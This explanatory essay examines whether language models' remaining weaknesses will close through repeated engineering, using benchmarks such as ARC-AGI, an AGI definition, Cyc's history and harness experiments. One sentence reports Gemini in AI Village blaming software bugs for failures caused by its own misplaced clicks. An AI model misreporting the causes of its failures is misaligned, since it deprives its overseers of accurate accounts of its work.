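# Will the remaining gaps in language models close by repeated improvement? The argument for superhuman AI by iteration, and the case for hard roadblocks

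## The argument and its five premises

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They write working software and answer science questions at doctoral level, but they also fail at things most people find easy. Some forecasters think that only a few of these failures remain, that each has an ordinary cause, and that engineers will keep fixing them until the models outperform the best people at everything.

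A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, put this view very plainly, apparently in May 2025, in a thread that had turned to poker. Nate Silver had argued that month, in *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, that specialised programs play poker well but ChatGPT is far from superhuman at it, and that poker tests general intelligence better than many of the tasks ChatGPT does well. Someone in the thread doubted that language models would ever reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Silver describes as matching or exceeding people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

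The commenter granted that gaps remained but asked how anyone could be sure they would last, given how many abilities the models had already acquired. The remaining gaps looked like a "relatively sparse list" of skills for which the models lacked training data, tools or "sub-components". Beyond that, ordinary improvement would continue "until 80th percentile coder becomes 99th percentile coder becomes superhuman coder", and likewise for maths, persuasion and other skills. The commenter accepted that hard roadblocks were possible, but thought there were fewer areas every day where one might still be found.

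### How developers make and test these models

A model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. In pretraining, developers run much of the public internet's text through the model, have it predict each next token (a word or part of a word), and adjust the weights so that the right token becomes a little more probable. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) compares this with the roughly 30 trillion tokens in a large public web crawl after duplicates are removed.

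Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and later training teaches it to answer questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. This second method needs training environments, which are simulated tasks with a checker.

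A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. In use, the model works from its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time, and from whatever its harness provides. The harness is the software that feeds the model information and runs its tools, which are outside programs such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Developers can also add a component, such as an image reader, to do something the model does badly. What a model learns during a conversation is lost afterwards unless something stores it. Continual learning, the lasting kind that people do on the job, is one of the remaining gaps.

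Developers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A typical one, SWE-bench, takes real bug reports and feature requests from software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a model's solution counts if the project's tests pass (Reiter 2025, *Good leaderboards gamed*). The pass rate measures programming skill only to the extent that the tasks resemble programming work and nobody has tuned the system to the test. Reiter complains that the big developers adjust both benchmarks and leaderboard rules to raise their scores. Pooling many benchmarks may not help much. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that most benchmarks are far from independent, and that the same biases probably shape which ones people build.

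The commenter's percentiles are ranks, so their meaning depends on the comparison group. An 80th-percentile coder writes better code than 80% of the group, which could be students, professionals or everyone who has ever written a script. Ranks also don't show how much better one coder is than another. Moving from the 80th to the 99th percentile might take one good year or a career. "Superhuman" is off the scale, because the ranking ends with the best person in it.

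Jaggedness is the unevenness of AI ability across tasks that people find about equally hard. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, traces the term to a study that Ethan Mollick co-wrote and credits Andrej Karpathy with spreading it. Her first example is that the leading models of late 2024 got about half the questions right on GPQA, a benchmark of doctoral-level questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

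### The premises

Spelled out, the comment's argument has five steps.

1. The remaining weaknesses form a short list.
2. Each exists because training data, a tool or a component is missing.
3. Supplying what is missing closes the gap, and developers can repeat this.
4. The same process carries a skill past average and expert level to superhuman.
5. Once every gap has closed, the whole system is at that level.

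Premises 1 to 4 are in the comment almost word for word. Premise 5 is only implied, in the phrase about everything else, but the argument depends on it because the conclusion concerns one system and the evidence concerns separate skills. The argument also depends on premise 4 more than it seems to. A gap here means a task on which a model does clearly worse than a competent person, so closing every gap gives a competent system. A superhuman system requires premise 4 to hold for every skill, including those that nobody has much commercial reason to improve.

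Premise 2 depends on what "component" means. If a component is anything a future researcher might invent and attach to a language model, then every conceivable weakness comes from a missing component and the premise can't be false. The premise is informative only if the missing thing is of a kind that developers already know how to supply. On that reading, a hard roadblock is a gap that more data, tools, components and computing power of the present kind would not close. A single hard roadblock is enough to refute the argument as stated, though a minor one would hardly change anyone's forecast.

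None of this is a proof, and the commenter didn't offer it as one. The reasoning is inductive: translation, maths, writing, code, chess and algorithm design once looked out of reach, the models came to do them well, so the remaining items will probably go the same way. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula for inferences of this type, gives a feel for how far that goes. Suppose n gaps have closed, none has held out, and nothing is known that distinguishes one gap from another. The probability that the next k gaps all close is then

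(n + 1) / (n + k + 1).

With the comment's six examples, the next gap has a 7/8 chance of closing, or about 88%. The chance that all of the next five close is 7/12, about 58%, and for the next twenty it is 7/27, about 26%. The argument therefore depends on the list of remaining gaps being short, since the same track record makes it unlikely that every gap on a long list will close.

The numbers themselves deserve little trust. Anyone could split "code" into thirty skills, or merge the remaining gaps into two, and get a different answer. The assumption that gaps are alike is worse. The open ones are open after years of well-funded work, which suggests that they are harder than the ones that fell early. On the other side, some may be open merely because nobody has bothered. The sceptic in the thread complained that the big companies did not use poker as a benchmark, and conceded that ten engineers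 and a dozen million dollars would surely improve Gemini's game. (Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) has since announced a poker benchmark.)

### Which premise each objection attacks

*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, gives a reason to doubt premise 1. It considers memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as candidates for what current systems lack, finds each debatable, and concludes, "I dunno what's missing, but something is". We can't count the gaps if we can't identify them. However, the essay also admits that it is getting harder to say what AI cannot do, which we would also expect if the list of gaps were shrinking.

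*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* disputes premise 2. It names six problems of basic research: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. None of these looks solvable by just adding a dataset or plug-in. But the essay also claims that language models have made no progress on any of them, which is too strong. Aschenbrenner describes a test involving Kalamang, a language that has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears on the internet. With a Kalamang textbook and dictionary in its context window, Gemini 1.5 Pro translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. This is a limited kind of data efficiency, since the model doesn't retain what it learned once the material is no longer in its context.

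François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, disputes premise 3. In an August 2024 talk, presented in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that apparent progress in the models' weak areas came from superficial, brittle fixes. If he is right, a developer who supplies the missing data gets the model to pass the test cases without closing the underlying gap.

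A milder doubt about premise 3 concerns the labour involved. The computer scientist Andrew Ng describes this work in the letter that opens The Batch's *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3, Runway's Interactive Worlds, Disney's Alliance With OpenAI* (2025). To improve a model in one niche of healthcare or finance, researchers find or generate a lot of relevant text, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many training environments, each for a narrow set of tasks. Ng expects this piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress, so he accepts the repetition in premise 3. But he also notes that people generalise much further from far less practice, and he foresees "many more years of hard work". If most niches need their own project, the list in premise 1 looks long. The commenter answered that training on one skill, especially coding, improves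 others.

Aschenbrenner, who is on the optimistic side, himself raises a difficulty for premise 4. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first learned by imitating expert games, then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. He calls finding an equivalent of that second stage for language models a key research problem and the key to passing human level. So the process that brings a model to expert level may not be the one that takes it further, and premise 4's claim that they are the same needs its own evidence.

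At the time, people disputed even the lower rungs of the commenter's ladder. Within weeks of the comment, Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, wrote that AI was useful but "so incredibly behind human intelligence". The Star's *Human coders are still better than AI, says this expert developer* (2025) reported his post as a rebuttal to Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, the heads of Meta and Anthropic, who were saying that AI could already take over some coding roles. By July 2026, Sanfilippo was writing that he wanted to soften the blow for programmers who were less prepared than he was for how people would work from now on. He is only one programmer, but AI companies had not impressed him easily.

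Toner's doubt concerns premise 5. She expects the unevenness to last because answers are easy to check in some tasks but not in others, some work involves adversaries who try to make the system fail, and some work is partly physical. She says AI may still surpass people at most or all things in the long run, but until then a system can be superb at one task and poor at a similar one, so it has no single level of ability.

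### Two claims that resemble it

This argument is separate from the claim that scale alone suffices, meaning that the same kind of model will reach AGI with more data and computing power, though people often confuse the two. Aschenbrenner thinks AGI by 2027 is plausible, yet he writes that developers are running out of internet text, that repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes, and that progress would level off without some new method. Someone who believes that making models bigger no longer brings worthwhile gains can still accept all five premises. Evidence against scaling weakens the argument only if it shows that improving data, tools and components fails as well.

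The other related claim is that AI will automate its own research and then remove its own weaknesses. Toner treats this as a standard reason for expecting jaggedness to disappear. The Hacker News commenter also mentioned it, as something the companies hoped for but that was "definitely not obvious yet". Automation mostly affects how fast the gaps would close, since the five premises would apply equally if human engineers did all the work. The argument would still need those premises, because AI research is itself a set of skills that a system has to become good at before it can repair its other weaknesses.

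### Unhobbling, and the gaps of 2024

The commenter's idea had a well-known predecessor in the book-length essay that Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), a seminar announcement, summarizes the essay's forecast. In it, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by a factor of about three a year, and "unhobbling" turns chatbots into agents. Together these produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that August that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

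Unhobbling means removing an obstacle that keeps a model from using an ability it already has. Aschenbrenner's first example is a person who must answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Early language models had to answer this way until users had them write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. He equates its effect on maths and reasoning problems with a more than tenfold increase in computing power. His best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates models. On METR's agentic tasks, where a model has to act and not just answer, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time. With the additional training it had received by release, it succeeded 20% of the time, and with better training, tools and surrounding software, nearly 40%.

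The base model stayed the same throughout, so those gains can't have come from a larger pretraining run, which supports premise 3. Even with the gains, the model failed to complete more than 60% of the tasks. Unhobbling is also in one respect a narrower idea than the comment's, because it releases an ability the model already has, whereas a model with a missing dataset may not have the ability at all.

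Aschenbrenner named five limitations that still held back the models of 2024: they did not think before answering, could not use a computer, managed only short exchanges, had no long-term memory, and knew nothing about the particular user or company.

Models no longer lack the ability to reason at length. He had calculated that a model could use a few hundred tokens of coherent reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. At 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour week of thought would take 240,000. He guessed that a little reinforcement learning might unlock longer reasoning, though he conceded in a footnote that this would require a new kind of training, which developers later found. Toner credits reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers for the rapid progress in maths and code, including gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Batch reported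 that by December 2025 OpenAI was selling GPT-5.2 with five settings for how much it should reason.

Models have since learned to use a computer and to work for longer stretches, though in 2025 they still did both clumsily. *AI #121 Part 1*, from about the middle of that year, describes models confusing the division and plus buttons of a calculator app. In AI Village, a public experiment that gives models computers and a shared goal, Gemini sold some merchandise and then blamed software bugs for a string of failures that mostly came from its own misplaced clicks. Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, which no model could have kept open two years earlier. Claude set prices and took orders, but it passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15 and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

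Memory and familiarity with the user have improved least. ChatGPT has had a form of memory since before GPT-5, and *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* gives a commercial reason to expect more. A company that has paid for a model to work something out does not want to pay again the next day. Aschenbrenner hoped that very long context windows would solve what he called the onboarding problem, by letting a model read the company's documents and messages as a new employee would. Toner's example of why that may fall short is a colleague who manages grant money at Georgetown University. The job involves several awkward web portals and some outdated guidance. Much of it consists of knowing whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone them, and a longer context window helps with that only if somebody has written it down.

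## Whether the list of weaknesses is short

The number of weaknesses depends on what one counts. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of counting. Psychology's lists of broad mental abilities have about ten to twenty entries. Lists of practical skills are much longer, with 232 work activities in an American database of occupations and about 14,000 skills in a European one. One can also count the tasks that people actually give to AI systems, though that list changes with prices and habits.

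A long list of failures can have few causes. For example, a model that forgets everything between sessions lacks one ability, but it will fail at some part of almost every job. Testing Premise 1 therefore requires counting causes, because developers repair causes. But nobody knows whether two failures share a cause until someone fixes one and checks whether the other persists.

*Do we already have AGI?*, by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists four kinds of task at which AI was still worse than almost everyone when Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model. AI could not manage anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. It was poor at visual manipulation and navigation, at dealing with people trying to scam it, and at judging its own confidence or learning from long experience. It also lagged behind experts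 at original research and at leading a company. Although Todd's list has only four items, tasks that take more than a couple of days make up a large part of paid work.

### Ten abilities and their scores

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list of abilities. Its 33 authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. They define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult, and they test for it with tests adapted from those psychologists give people.

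Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists built it with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones, according to the summary in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as touch and motor skill, and give each domain 10 points out of 100.

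| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that need deduction, induction or planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
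| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from earlier sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

To pass the storage tests, a model must recall things like the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it yesterday, or the household's grocery list. Both models scored zero on all of them. That is partly because the list separates storage from retrieval, which an older form of the theory treats as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept them together, GPT-5 would have scored 4 points out of 20 for long-term memory, and no domain would be at zero.

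GPT-5 had gaps in eight of the ten domains, with full marks only in the other two (mathematics, and reading and writing). But the domains consist of 47 separately scored parts, and GPT-5 missed full marks on 26 of them, compared with 37 for GPT-4. Closing eleven gaps in less than two and a half years is a good record, though four of those were in mathematics. GPT-5 scored zero on 18 of the 26 that remained.

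There is also some doubt about using human tests on machines. A psychologist can measure a person's reasoning with a few dozen puzzles because people who solve those usually solve others of the same kind, but this may not be true of a machine. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), it remains open whether the adapted tests measure the same property in machines as in people, and whether the conditions for memory, tools and prompts are comparable.

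Morris and colleagues give an example of how differently abilities can combine in a model. They express each score as a distance from the human average, in standard deviations:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation.

On a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of expert human contestants. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2% (standard deviation 22.8). A person with that profile would be unusual. Domains that summarize people's abilities well may therefore hide a model's weaknesses, because a model's good score on the tested part of a domain is weaker evidence of its ability in the rest than a person's would be.

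Other researchers who start from the same psychology arrive at a different list. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, written for Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose ten faculties, including attention, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions and social cognition, none of which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a separate domain. They leave out speed, which they regard as partly a matter of hardware and networks. They think earlier tests of progress toward AGI miss parts of human cognition, and they call their own list a starting point. They also find large gaps in the available benchmarks for attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition, which make weaknesses in those areas harder to count.

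Nobody appears to have published a full score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still gave figures only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, announced a dashboard to track progress on the definition but gave no score. Todd thought GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory when it had the right software around it, but highly doubted it would reach 100%. The 57% is therefore more than a year out of date, and quoting it as the state of the art would understate what models can do.

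### What Khoja and Hiscott expect engineers to close

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an article in the online publication AI Frontiers, goes through the missing points. It is not an independent check on the list, because Adam Khoja is one of the definition's 33 authors and Hendrycks gave substantial input. The article sorts advances into three sizes. Business-as-usual work is incremental. A standard breakthrough is about as large as the step to the first reasoning models in 2024. A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as the pretrained Transformer did (the Transformer is the network design behind today's language models). Khoja and Hiscott think the remaining gaps need a lot of business-as-usual work, one standard breakthrough and probably no paradigm shift.

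Khoja and Hiscott can point to measured progress on several gaps. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are in a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, still below the average person. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close the remaining gap in both cases. They expect the same for speed. GPT-5 already read, wrote and calculated much faster than people, and was slow mainly with images, sound and computer use.

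For hallucination and hearing, their evidence is that another company was already doing better. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, which tests models on very specific facts without internet access. Anthropic's Claude models gave false answers much less often, though still more often than people. In audio, a startup called Sesame AI had better voice models than the largest companies, which suggests that those companies had not made sound a priority. This is decent evidence that a gap is not a hard roadblock, because somebody had already narrowed it with known methods.

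Proponents of the iteration argument attribute most of the models' remaining trouble with reasoning to poor visual perception. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test about completing patterns of shapes, leading models scored 15 to 40 points better when they received the puzzles as text, and then beat most people. When an engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, the models did much worse, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

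Khoja and Hiscott's case is weakest on world modelling, an intuitive grasp of how physical things behave. IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta, tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, and the best models did only slightly better than chance. There was no trend to extrapolate and no better competitor to copy. Khoja and Hiscott mention that Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI researcher, thinks this may need more fundamental advances. They answer only that general progress tends to improve many things at once, so they would not be surprised if ordinary work improved this too.

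Long-term memory storage is the one gap they think requires a breakthrough. Long context windows can imitate memory for a while, but not over weeks or months. They suggest the solution may involve lasting updates to the model's weights. They also quote Dario Amodei, who said in August 2025 that ideas very close to existing ones could perhaps solve the problem.

If their diagnoses are right, the list of causes is much shorter than the list of 26 gaps. Trouble with images and sound would explain 18 of the 43 points GPT-5 missed: all those in visual processing, auditory processing and working memory, and the two in induction. It might also explain some of the seven points missing for speed, because several speed tests use images or sound. Memory storage would account for another 10 points and retrieval for 6. Only two points remain, one for culture and one for a card-sorting test in which the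 player must work out the rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

This is the best support for premise 1, but it creates a problem for the whole argument. A gap that needs a new method is a hard roadblock, even if someone finds the method within two years. So if Khoja and Hiscott are right about memory, their optimistic list already contains a hard roadblock, though it may contain none if Amodei is right that existing ideas are nearly enough.

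### New tests and new gaps

A list of known gaps can be short because researchers have not found the others. Todd guesses that even 100% on the ten domains would not amount to AGI, because some missing abilities will be hard to turn into a benchmark. The ARC-AGI tests are a good way to examine this worry, since their makers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop, now runs the series. In January 2025 it announced that future versions would aim to shrink the gap in basic human abilities toward zero (ARC Prize, 2025). In the first two versions, the solver sees examples of one pattern changing into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new case. The third, launched on 25 March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions (ARC Prize, 2026).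 The player has to explore, work out the goal, and reach it.

The table gives some of the leading scores. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports the 3.0%, and the 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own table for GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best model in the launch paper | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
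| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The 0.50% is from ARC Prize's revised launch paper. In the first version, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

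These percentages depend on how many actions a model takes, so they are not shares of puzzles solved. To score each level, the human number of actions is divided by the model's number and the result is squared, with a maximum of 100%. The human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%, and halving its actions would quadruple its score. Some of the rise from 7.8% to 30.2% could come from using fewer actions, although Claude Opus 5 also solved five environments that no model had solved before.

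The choice of human comparison also matters for the older tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, while the human average in the data that Morris and colleagues use is 64.2%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1, so it had closed the gap with the average person but not with those two testers.

A sceptic can say that each new test exposed a gap that was missing from everyone's list. This is mostly true of ARC-AGI-3. Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 full marks for planning; their sample question asks for a travel schedule that satisfies several constraints. Months later, stronger models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's games, where they had to plan without being told the goal. The list of ten did include a similar test, card sorting, which GPT-5 failed. But that test was worth only one point out of 100, so readers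 could not have predicted from the total how badly models would do.

An optimist can point to how quickly the gaps closed. Models took years to do well on ARC-AGI-1. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to 95.0% in 16 months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to 62.7%, or 99.9% with the other harness, in a little over five months. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more actions than people, even in games the models solved. But in the run with OpenAI's context features at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

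The two readings are compatible. If new gaps come to light at a steady rate, the average number open at once is that rate multiplied by the average time a gap stays open, a result known as Little's law. If one new test a year exposes a gap, an average of 1.3 gaps are open when each lasts 16 months, and 0.4 when each lasts five months. So the list can stay short even if new gaps never stop appearing. But under Laplace's rule, the chance that every gap will close depends on the total number still to come, including those nobody has found, and we can't infer that number from a short list today.

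A model can also close the gap on a test without closing it elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and so could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

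ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, so it does not claim that Astra is AGI. For its next tests it is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI. Most people can't do either, so this choice may be a sign that puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI are running out, at least among puzzles that fit on a small screen and have a right answer. It is much weaker evidence about work such as Todd's bathroom renovation, where a proper test would take weeks and involve a contractor.

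### Cyc and the list of common sense

The Cyc project shows what can go wrong when people try to finish such a list. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to give machines common sense by having people write it down. His staff entered statements in a formal language, for example that people stay dead once they have died, and a program drew logical conclusions from them. Lenat hoped that with enough of this knowledge, the system could learn the rest by reading.

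In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts its eventual size at about 30 million statements, which took some $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That is over a hundred times the estimate, though many of the statements were simple facts rather than rules. Cycorp, which Lenat founded to continue the work, attracted some commercial and government customers. But Cyc never became able to learn most things for itself, and it did not become a general intelligence.

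Cyc's staff could always find another piece of common sense that the system lacked, because every new situation involved facts nobody had thought to write down. A developer who fixes a language model one failure at a time could likewise keep finding new failures. The narrow training environments that Andrew Ng describes look rather like this approach.

However, the analogy fails in an important way, because language models acquire knowledge from text in bulk and nobody has to identify each missing fact. Pretraining supplied most of what Cyc's staff were still adding after decades, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave even GPT-4 full marks for common sense. Training also changes a model's weights in ways that can affect tasks nobody trained it on, whereas a new statement in Cyc helped only where the program could draw a logical conclusion from it.

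But this also partly weakens the commenter's argument, because adding more statements of the same kind did not give Cyc common sense, and the success came from a different method. Common sense was a hard roadblock for hand-written knowledge, even though in 1986 it had looked like a list of 250,000 items.

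## Gaps closed by tools and added components

Developers of language models attach hand-written programs to their models, though they don't write common sense down by hand as Cyc's staff did. This works very well for some weaknesses, most clearly long multiplication. If premise 2 is right, many gaps may need nothing more than such programs.

### How a tool call works

Suppose a user asks for 4,738 × 6,259, which is 29,655,142. A model that answers directly writes the digits from left to right, so it has to commit itself to the millions before it has worked out anything smaller. People start from the right because of the carries. The thousands digit, for example, depends on four products and a carry of 10 from the hundreds:

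36 + 35 + 6 + 48 + 10 = 135,

so the digit is 5 and 13 carries over. The model has to do all of this within the calculation that produces the next token, and that calculation has a fixed number of steps. The first digits usually come out right because a rough estimate is enough for them, and the last digit depends only on 8 × 9. The middle digits are where errors tend to occur.

Writing out the steps helps because the model can read its earlier lines. But multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products, which is 16 in this example and 400 for two 20-digit numbers. If a model has an independent 99.9% chance of getting each product right, it has only a 67% chance of getting all 400 right (0.999 to the power of 400), and it still has to add them up.

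With a code interpreter, the harness puts a description of the available tools and the format for requesting them into the context window before the conversation starts. When the question arrives, the model predicts text as usual, but the most probable continuation is a request in that format, containing the line `print(4738 * 6259)`. The harness recognises the request, pauses the model and runs the code. It then adds the output, 29655142, to the context window and restarts the model, which continues from this longer text and writes a sentence containing the number.

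The model copied eight digits into a very common line of code, the computer's processor multiplied the numbers, and the model copied out the result. Language models are good at copying, and longer numbers only give them more to copy, since the processor handles every carry exactly. The model can still choose the wrong calculation. If it applies the wrong tax rate to a price, the interpreter will calculate exactly with that wrong rate. The model also has to recognise when to call the tool, which it learns in training.

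### Closing a gap or hiding it

For most purposes, the interpreter removes the need for the skill, as a calculator does for an accountant. A search engine supplies information the model lacks. A model whose training data ends in June can't know who won an election that September, however well it reasons, but it can look up the result. It must still choose a query, judge the pages and draw the right conclusion, so search helps little if it does those things badly.

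Other tools only hide a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". Developers use a system's strengths to make up for its weaknesses, which makes the system look more general than it is. Their examples include using a long context window in place of lasting memory and search in place of reliable recall. Search lets a model look up a fact it would otherwise make up, but it doesn't improve the model's recall.

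The same tool can supply information in one task and hide a weakness in another. Search supplies missing information about the September election, but it hides a weakness when the fact was already in the training data. One way to tell which is happening is to make the task longer or less familiar, or remove the tool, and see whether a failure that matters returns. Even arithmetic doesn't fully pass this test. A model with a code interpreter may overlook an invoice that is ten times too large, because noticing the error takes a rough mental estimate and nobody asked for a calculation.

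How much a hidden weakness matters depends on the question. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the same underlying abilities as people, so for them a workaround is a distraction. An employer mostly cares whether the work gets done. The iteration argument is about performance, so the employer's standard suits it better, as long as the workaround is reliable across the whole job and not just in a demonstration.

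### One model, two harnesses

A harness can make a large difference even when it adds no calculator or search engine. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's context features, preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. It also used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long history with a summary.

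| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. With effort held equal, the adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made that comparison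 in its own coverage of the launch.

OpenAI had already described the likely mechanism in July, after investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh before each move, and in a long game it could no longer see its early moves. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

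It's less clear how much each setting contributed. With reasoning off, Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised its score by 61.5 points. Much of that gain presumably came from the handling of the history. The low score at low effort in the Standard harness is also odd. Perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the notes, which are preserved.

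Astra had the same weights in both sets of runs, so an inability to learn the games can't explain most of the points it missed with the Standard harness. It lacked ordinary software, as premise 2 predicts. But the result is weaker evidence for premise 3. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the Standard harness removed something Astra normally has, and restoring that doesn't amount to closing a gap.

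ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The harness supplies everything needed to solve them and leaves the model to decide what to write down. By that standard, Astra's inadequate note-taking is a gap, but it is doubtful that anyone needs to close it as long as the adapter is available.

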